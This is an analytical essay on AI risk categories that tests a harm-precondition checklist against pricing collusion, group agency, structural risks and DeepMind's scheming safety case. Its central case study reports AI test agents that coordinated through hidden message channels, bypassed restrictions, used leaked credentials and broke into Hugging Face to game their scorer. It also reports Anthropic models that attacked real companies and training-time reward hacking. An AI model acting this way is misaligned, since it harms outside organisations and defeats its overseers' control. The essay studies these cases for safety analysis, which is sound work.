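The second row applies Ward and colleagues' test for intent. If rivals' prices were guaranteed to stay high, a firm would do better to cut its own price than to hold it. So a firm that holds its price to stop rivals from cutting theirs intends their prices, and therefore the prices customers pay, to stay high. This harm is a means to profit, so it counts as intended even on the narrow reading, although no person asked for it.

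It is less certain that actual models reason this way. Fish and colleagues' rewound simulations suggest that concern about price wars does affect GPT-4. But in Lee's markets, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to a rival's new price cut with one of their own only about a fifth of the time. Keeping a high price when rivals rarely retaliate looks more like inertia than strategy, though an agent that never tries a cut can't learn that its rivals rarely retaliate.

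A high price doesn't always mean collusion, either. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, which every firm had happened to choose in the first round. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have under competition, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. This is closer to miscoordination, since customers and firms both lost.

The book spiral and the Flash Crash don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. The programs had different goals, but it is hard to say they failed to cooperate, because they were mostly reacting to prices and volumes. Hammond and colleagues treat such feedback separately, as one of several risk factors that can make multi-agent failures more likely.

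### When the group is the agent

The main defense of the checklist is that analysts should look for intent in the group as well as in its members. People naturally say that a company meant to pollute a river even if nobody on its board wanted to. If groups can have intentions, perhaps a group of AI systems that causes harm intends it even when no member does.

List and Pettit (2011) carefully defend this idea in *Group Agency*. For them, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on its representations to pursue those goals. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised so that its beliefs and goals are reasonably consistent with one another and guide what its members do.

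The members' opinions don't settle what the group believes or intends. Suppose three AI systems run the town's water company together. They consider cutting off the dialysis clinic's water so that the company can buy the clinic's land, and each would recommend this only if the answer to all three questions below is yes.

| | Would the land make money? | Would cutting the water close the clinic? | Would the company get away with it? | Recommends cutting the water? |
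|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| System 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's three members vote on the recommendation, the clinic keeps its water, but the decision contradicts the company's answers to the three questions. If they vote on each question and the company acts on the answers, it cuts off the water and so has a plan to close the clinic for profit that all three members would have advised against. An analyst who interviewed the systems one at a time would find no such intent in any of them and would wrongly mark it as absent for the company.

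So the reply is correct about some groups. Such a group needs somewhere to keep shared beliefs and goals, a procedure for keeping them consistent, and a way to act on them. A practical test is to disturb the group and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to reach the same result. Failing is good evidence that the group isn't an agent, but passing doesn't prove that it is one, because a ball pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back to the bottom.

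The booksellers fail the test because once profnath's price dropped to $106.23, bordeebook's came down too, and nothing in the pair acted to restore a price of $23 million. The traders in the Flash Crash also fail, since a five-second pause was enough to reverse the fall in price. Waddell & Reed is a group agent, as most companies are, but its goal was to protect the shares it held.

Among these cases, Calvano and colleagues' programs are the best candidates for a group agent, because they punished a price cut and then returned to high prices. But each program's own reasons explain this behavior without any shared belief or joint decision. Firms whose human managers meet, agree on prices and appoint someone to catch cheats are a much more plausible group agent. So might be AI agents that can pool information and divide up work, like the swarm that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in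 July 2026.

An analyst can therefore keep intent on the list by extending it to groups, but has to identify the groups before they do harm. That means looking for shared memory, message channels and voting rules between systems that different teams may have approved separately. If the analyst calls any set of systems a group agent once it has caused harm, "intent" will again mean only that harm occurred. Loops like the booksellers' have no shared goal to find, but either seller could have stopped the spiral by adding a maximum price to its program.

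## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the booksellers' programs, which only reacted to each other's prices, these agents shared findings and divided up the work. This is a hard case for a precondition checklist because the agents clearly had aims, but no person seems to have wanted the attack.

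The two main accounts came out on 26 August. One is the technical report by OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

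OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of one research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it.

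Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The full set of 898 included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. They took control of some of the company's servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

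### Intending the break-in and intending the harm

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's files would show how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, so the ranking of the motives is less certain than the motives themselves. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's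 version didn't check their methods. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

By Ward and colleagues' test, the agents intended to get Hugging Face's private files, and the break-in was their means, since they would have had little reason to break in if someone had handed the files over. They didn't intend for Hugging Face to have to rebuild its systems or lose its customers' trust, because they would still have needed to break in to learn about the scorer even if those losses had been certain to happen anyway. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

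The loss of privacy is harder to classify. Part of the harm to Hugging Face was that outsiders read its private files, which is what the agents were trying to do. If lost privacy counts as harm, the agents intended harm even on the narrow reading, but if only damage and expense count, the harm was a side effect. A checklist therefore needs to define "harm" as carefully as "intent".

The agents also knew they had no permission. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it saw serious ethical risks, but went on using stolen credentials. An agent that sees such risks and continues is at least reckless, if that word can apply to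 a program.

### One agent and the swarm

Each of the 700 agents had intent in the sense just described, and each had opportunity because nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. OpenAI had tried to deny the agents access, but they bypassed the restrictions and used login details that other people had left exposed online.

Capability is less clear. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone, though they ran no experiment to check. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs but built on what others had posted. In May, during training, an agent looking for a missing file had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login. A lone agent might therefore have managed a smaller intrusion.

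Changing one agent would have made almost no difference. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went on without it. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The swarm as a whole arguably counts as a group agent. Its members shared a false belief about the scorer and a goal of fooling it. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn from the result. They could also veto one another's plans. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a dataset asked for consent, was vetoed and dropped the idea. When an agent in charge of a shared file stopped answering, another announced a countdown and took over,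 as one would expect in a group with a goal.

The swarm was also badly organised, with agents ignoring requests to pause and interfering with each other's work. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though that may also be because the agents had found little there about the scorer.

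Treating the swarm as one agent changes the assessment of capability more than the assessment of intent. Most members of the swarm shared the group's goal, unlike the three AI systems that voted on the clinic's water, so an analyst who had read each member's reasoning separately would have found the intent.

### The staff and the company

The staff who set up the test controlled both the agents and the network, so they had the capability and access to expose Hugging Face to the agents. There is no evidence that any of them wanted an intrusion, so on the narrow reading they had no intent. They had told the agents to attack a practice program in one particular way, and stolen answers would have spoiled their measurements.

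On a wider reading, it matters what each of them knew. OpenAI gives this sequence:

1. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
2. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same sort of thing. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
3. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders then found signs that somebody had taken administrative control of it.
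4. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That could support a charge of negligence against some staff. Recklessness would require that someone knew of the risk to outsiders, and OpenAI's report doesn't identify anyone who did. In the report, OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

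OpenAI looks more reckless than its employees do individually. By 7 July, they had between them seen agents send each other messages, reach the internet and take over an internal service. Anyone who knew all three facts would have found it hard to call an attack on an outsider unforeseeable, but perhaps nobody knew all three. Whether OpenAI was reckless therefore depends on whether a company counts as knowing everything its employees separately know.

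In the table below, the damage to Hugging Face means the cost and disruption, leaving aside the loss of privacy.

| Candidate | Capability | Access | Intent to break in | Intent to damage Hugging Face | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Doubtful for the whole attack | Present, against OpenAI's wishes | Present on the narrow reading | Only on a wide reading, as recklessness | Present |
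| The swarm | Present | Present, against OpenAI's wishes | Present on the narrow reading, if the swarm is an agent | Only on a wide reading, as recklessness | Present |
| The staff | Present, through the agents | Present | Only if negligence counts | Only if negligence counts | Present |
| The company | Present, through the agents | Present | Only on a wide reading, and arguable even then | Only on a wide reading, and arguable even then | Present |

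On the narrow reading of intent, the damage is a counterexample to the checklist because none of the candidates for intent aimed to cause it, but the break-in is not a counterexample if an AI system can have intent. A defender of the checklist can also fairly point out that blocking access would have prevented both the break-in and the damage, whatever the agents wanted. But a safety team that looked for intent only among people would have found nobody who wanted to attack Hugging Face, and might have approved the test.

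### What each label would have recommended

Willison (2026) calls the attack "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and OpenAI calls its models' actions "unintended". Both words are accurate about the people but misleading about the agents, which knew they were breaking into somebody else's systems. Still, thinking about accidents before the test would have pointed OpenAI to useful precautions: checking the 198 unsolved tasks, giving agents an accepted way to report that a task was impossible, and keeping the tests switched off until somebody had fully explained the earlier alerts.

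The evidence best supports calling the intrusion misalignment, in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the agents acted knowingly and against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, but OpenAI discovered this only when it searched its records after the attack.

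A developer worried about misalignment would have read the agents' reasoning during training and stopped rewarding the cheats. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software in its products can reduce the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary results, but if they hold up, OpenAI could have greatly reduced the risk without training a better model.

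Whether this was also an emergent multi-agent failure depends on the scale of the harm in question. Probably no agent would have carried out the whole attack alone, but one might have carried out part of it. Treating the incident as a multi-agent failure draws attention to a warning that is easy to miss when looking at agents individually. In the first message that OpenAI has traced, on 12 May, an agent only asked whether anyone had a missing file. The message was harmless in itself, but it showed that agents meant to be isolated could communicate. A developer watching for multi-agent failures would have stopped the run, closed the channel and taught its agents to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

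Much less evidence supports calling the intrusion a structural risk. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues examined whether competition or deadlines affected the decision to restart the tests. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. A structural analysis would have recommended common rules for testing dangerous capabilities. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that its security experts still see open questions about what the industry's standards should be, but OpenAI could have stopped its own tests without waiting for those standards.

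Copies of a model also complicate Shah and colleagues' test for structural risk, which is whether changing one system would have prevented the harm. If each running copy counts as a system, the answer is no, since one agent refused to take part and the harm still happened. If the research model counts as one system, the answer is probably yes, because retraining it would have changed about 95% of the attackers at once. The second count is more useful to a developer, who can retrain a model but can't reason with 700 copies one by one.

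### The breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

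A model that believes it is attacking a practice target intends to break in, but not to break into a real company. The three models differed in how long they could plausibly hold that belief. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Mythos 5 recognised early that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real and released malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on with the attack.

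Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for most of what happened, but Opus 4.7 is an exception. Anthropic explains that the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but in its more detailed account, Anthropic attributes that reasoning to only two of the four runs.

An accident checklist would have helped a lot with Anthropic's tests. It would have included checking every connection to the internet and telling the model accurately which systems it may attack. Accurate instructions would have helped much less at OpenAI, where the agents already knew that Hugging Face was off limits.

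## Testing the list on structural risks

OpenAI and Anthropic could each have prevented their models' break-ins by running their tests differently. A structural risk may remain no matter what any one company does, even if everyone involved is competent and well-meaning and every machine works as planned.

### Wars that start from fear

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause it. Armies travelled by rail on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and could not mobilise only partially. This was dangerous in a crisis where, as many scholars argue, governments were mostly acting defensively and were unsure what the others would do. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. The case is better as an illustration than as proof, because historians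 and political scientists still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could hit back. AI might expose these forces by combining and interpreting data fast enough to track missiles, submarines and command systems.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could change a leader's decision. Suppose she only wants to limit the damage to her own country, and in a crisis she thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will attack. While both sides' weapons are hidden, a war does 100 units of damage to her country whoever starts it, because the victim can always hit back. Once both sides can find each other's weapons, whoever strikes first suffers only 40, while the victim still suffers 100.

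| | Expected loss if she strikes first | Expected loss if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are hidden | 100 | 50 |
| Weapons can be found | 40 | 50 |

She waits in the first case and strikes in the second, though her aims are the same in both. Her rival can make the same calculation, which makes him more likely to strike and gives her more reason to fear him. AI might play no part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

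Neither war is a clean counterexample to the precondition checklist, because all four conditions hold at the moment of launch. A leader who strikes first intends harm even on the narrow reading, since she aims to destroy her rival's weapons as a means of protecting her country. But the checklist treats intent as something an actor brings to a situation, whereas here the situation creates it. An analyst who examined both governments a year earlier would have found that neither wanted a war and marked intent as absent.

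### Five firms and a safety step

In other structural cases, nobody aims at harm at any stage. Suppose that five firms sell AI systems, and each can gain 3 (in millions of dollars, say) by skipping a safety test. Each skip also costs every firm 1, including the one that skips, because accidents make customers distrust the whole industry. A firm's result is therefore

> result = 3 if it skips (0 if it doesn't) − the number of firms that skip

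| Other firms that skip | Result if this firm skips | Result if it runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |

Skipping the test leaves the firm 2 better off in every row, because it gains 3 and bears only 1 of the 5 that the industry loses as a result. If all five firms reason this way, they all skip the test and each ends at −2, whereas each would have ended at 0 if they had all run it.

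Now suppose that one firm abstains on principle.

| | Number of skips | Total harm to the five firms | Abstaining firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five skip | 5 | 25 | (none abstains) |
| One abstains | 4 | 20 | −4 |
| One abstains, and a rival takes over its business and skips the test there too | 5 | 25 | −5 |

The abstainer reduces the harm by a fifth if its customers stay with it or go without. If they switch to a rival, the harm doesn't fall at all, and the abstainer ends up 3 worse off than if it had skipped the test like everyone else.

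None of the five firms intends the harm by Ward and colleagues' definition, because each would still skip the safety test to gain 3 even if the others were certain to suffer their losses anyway. The total harm of 25 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that harm requires intent. The counterexample fails if knowledge counts as intent, because each firm knows what losses it will cause the others by skipping the test.

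A fine of more than 2 for each skipped test would make running the test the better choice in every row. The firms might vote for the fine, since they all prefer 0 to −2. A promise to test wouldn't work without a penalty, because each firm would gain by breaking it. But real firms may not face these payoffs. If customers paid each firm over 2 extra for a tested product, for example, no firm would skip the test.

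### When someone else will take the next step

The rival that takes over the abstainer's business illustrates a more general idea. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

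Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety as one of these processes, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. He also cites policy research showing that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle instead.

His main illustration is a story about what he calls the Production Web:

1. Competing companies adopt AI software that does most of their managers' work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
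2. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. They replace their remaining staff, with generous severance pay.
3. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they are harming consumers. Regulators can't keep track of what they are doing.
4. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water or oxygen runs out.

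Critch then varies the scenario. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business until the stricter countries relax theirs. Each version ends the same way because the same competitive pressure drives it.

Critch gives a similar example about war. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the system retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, it alerts human officers who have orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, so leaving the last step to people makes no difference if they must follow the same rule. Critch accepts that this is also an accident, and that a more reliable detector would help.

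These stories explain the idea but aren't evidence that real markets behave this way, because Critch chose how each one ends. The Production Web also may not need a structural explanation, since its software has opaque goals that it learned in training and could simply be misaligned. A management program that served its shareholders would presumably warn them that the company was about to use up their drinking water.

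The structural reply is that shareholders might tell an obedient program to stop consulting them because rivals that consult less can act faster. Each program would still follow its instructions, but people would lose control of the overall system. The risk depends largely on how much of an advantage a company gains by leaving people out. Owners can keep watch if the advantage is small, but if it is large, companies whose owners do so may go out of business.

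### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control because of what institutions choose to measure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can use it to learn which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well institutions can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

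Institutions would therefore give AI systems proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A police force might use the number of complaints as a proxy for safety. At first, complaints fall because the streets are safer. Later, the system reduces them further by hiding the police's failures and intimidating people who complain. People can correct the proxy for a while, but eventually the corrections become too complicated to work out without AI, and relying on AI introduces new proxies. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

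*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists this scenario among the risks that can arise without malice or incompetence. That description fits the people in the scenario, but Christiano presents it as a result of failing to build AI systems that try to do what we want. A system that intimidates people to reduce complaints also intends the intimidation, as a means to that end. Someone using the checklist could therefore catch this harm by looking for intent in AI systems as well as in people. One commenter on Christiano's post warned against reading his scenarios as harmless drift, because systems with badly chosen goals could end up controlling armies.

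Disobedient or badly instructed AI isn't necessary for people to lose control, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. (Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, is one of the co-authors.) They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them:

- Companies need workers, who then have money to spend. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.
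- Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.
- Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out.

If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, institutions have one less reason to look after people. Strikes, boycotts and protests also lose force when nobody needs the people taking part. A company or a country that keeps humans in these roles anyway may fall behind competitors that don't.

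Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money at a time when it no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against such a tax.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even richer than before, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. This gradual loss of power could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

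This would be a very clear counterexample to the checklist if it happened. A company that replaces its accountants wants to lower its costs, not end human influence, and it couldn't do that by itself. But Kulveit and colleagues are making a prediction, and others doubt that people would let it come true.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that their account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

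Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention than Kulveit and colleagues give it. They mention it mainly to suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But his historical examples are only partly reassuring, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when people still have leverage but may not yet see much reason to use it.

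He thinks society could instead split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who oppose it. If the two groups fought, many people would intend harm, so the checklist would be more useful than in the quiet decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Harms that make other harms worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) covers both deliberate and unintended harms. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of interacting harms. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, and that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He also claims that the combined damage could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

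He supports the second claim with four ways in which some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with others:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which makes it harder to govern.
- Responding to one harm uses up money and staff. During the Covid pandemic, for example, British hospitals had little spare capacity at peak times.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, so those with the most power to act may have little reason to do so. The closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.
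- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is in control, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak and divided to stop them, even if a healthy society could have stopped them.

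Assessing harms one at a time gives wrong estimates when the harms interact. Suppose that a year of cyberattacks would do 10 units of harm to a country by itself and mass unemployment would do 20, but the two together would do 50, because a government busy with unrest is slow to repair its hospitals' computers. An analyst who uses the checklist on the attacks alone would estimate their harm at 10. But if the unemployment happens anyway, deterring the attackers would reduce the total from 50 to 20, preventing 30 units of harm, three times the analyst's estimate. The checklist is still a good way to find safeguards against the attackers, but the analyst would undervalue them.

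Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on how things might go badly, but acknowledges that harms can offset one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He also assumes that at first no single actor dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow.

### Whether a list for each actor would be enough

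A defender of the checklist can object that structures don't do anything by themselves. Leaders order strikes, firms skip tests and managers replace staff. Every structural harm therefore depends on individual choices, and an analyst would find the harm by applying the list to each actor in turn.

The premise is true, and Critch accepts it. He says we could attribute humanity's end in the Production Web to many agents, none of them mainly responsible, or to the competitive pressure they were under. He compares this to describing the human body in terms of chemistry or biology. Both explanations can be correct, but they suggest different remedies, and Critch wants both: giving every agent a strong preference for human survival and reducing the competitive pressure.

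The list could still miss the harm. Suppose that a thousand companies each automate a thousandth of all jobs. An analyst who asks whether each company is capable of disempowering humanity will correctly answer no every time, and so clear them all. If the analyst asks instead whether each company contributes to the harm, they will flag all thousand, including many whose software does a lot of good, and still won't know how much automation is too much.

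The list also points to the wrong kind of remedy when actors are replaceable. Blocking one condition for one firm stops that firm from skipping the test, but a rival may then take its business and skip the test instead. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who advised Critch on the idea, thinks roles in a market explain such outcomes better than particular firms do. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to gain control of their regulator. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

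The individualist is right that a remedy eventually has to work through individual choices. The fine in the five-firm game changes the harm only by changing what each firm chooses, and the regulator has to find out which firms skipped. But to set the fine, it needs to know that a firm gains 3 by skipping and bears 1 of the cost. It wouldn't learn either number by checking a firm's capability, access, intent and opportunity.

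Looking at individual actors is also more useful when they are few and hard to replace. In the nuclear example, if one leader decides to wait, no third country attacks instead, so persuading either leader could matter a great deal. A firm that knowingly skips a safety test can still deserve blame, even if a rival would have done the same.

### Whether "structural" can guide action

The other objection is that "structural" is too vague to measure or act on. Almost any harm has incentives behind it, so a definition such as "mostly due to incentives" has to specify what "mostly" means. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* has two authors, one of whom later came close to this view, commenting that sorting risks into accident, misuse and structure mostly adds confusing abstraction.

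This is a fair criticism of the label. People use it in different ways, as the dispute over whether structure is a category or a perspective shows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to be more exact by rating each risk on several dimensions. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, which here means that no single agent sets off a single defining event. But it rates three other dimensions, including the competence of whoever is involved, as "variable". An analyst can use these ratings to identify the sort of risk, but not to judge how large it is or when to worry.

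A claim about a particular structure can be much more precise than the label. In the five-firm game, anyone can check whether skipping testing is profitable and calculate what fine would stop it. Real industries are harder to measure, but a regulator can still ask how much a firm loses in sales by testing for a month. Critch admits that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

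Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure gradual disempowerment. In the economy, they would track the share of output that comes from AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much popular content people still create. In politics, they would look at how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

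These things can be counted, so the charge that structural risk can't be measured is too strong. But Kulveit and colleagues don't know where the dangerous thresholds are, or how to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing them. Familiar statistics could also mislead. In their simplified model, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete, so someone watching wages would see good news until late in the process. By Christiano's argument, an official measure of human influence could itself become a proxy, and governments might then use AI to improve the figure without giving people any more influence.

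Acting on a structural risk is also difficult, especially between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that governments need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance, and a credible way to punish violations. They point out that governments have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out specific chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each government could have argued that its emissions made little difference, but the treaty gave them all a list of substances and a timetable.

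## Checking a necessity claim in a safety case

An analyst who uses an incomplete checklist to look for dangers may overlook some. The consequences can be worse when a developer uses the list to argue that a system is safe, because people may then switch the system on and stop looking. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries keep their safety cases up to date for as long as a system runs, and AI developers have begun to write them too.

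### An argument from two missing abilities

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, when people use it inside the company. Its argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
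2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm even if it is misaligned. Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about language models and how people deploy them, using those facts to pursue an objective, and seeking out more of them.

This is a checklist of two preconditions, and intent is not one of them. DeepMind assumes that the model has harmful aims and argues that it would fail anyway. That is a sensible way to begin, because proving that a model has no harmful aims is harder than showing that it lacks an ability.

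The reasoning is valid, but the tests behind the second premise are useful only to the extent that the first premise holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests leave a 5% chance that the model has the stealth and an independent 10% chance that it has the awareness. The maximum risk of severe harm then depends on which of the two are really necessary for that harm.

| What severe harm really requires | Upper limit on the risk |
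|---|---|
| Both stealth and awareness | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% |
| Stealth only | 5% |
| Awareness only | 10% |
| Neither | The tests set no limit |

Better tests would lower the first three limits but wouldn't help at all in the last row.

### What outside reviewers found

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

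Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then went through the argument step by step and listed its "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim or an inference might fail. They also brainstormed ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

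The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and possible weaknesses. They held it to the standard they thought appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a model. That standard may be too strict, since they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or meant it only as research.

DeepMind supports the stealth premise by comparing AI systems with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison. The comparison supports the premise only if oversight really has prevented severe harm by employees, the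 company watches AI at least as closely as it watches people, and AI systems are similar enough to people. DeepMind had itself listed reasons to doubt this. For example, an AI system may act too fast for people to respond or write code too advanced for them to understand, and the company may save money by watching it less closely.

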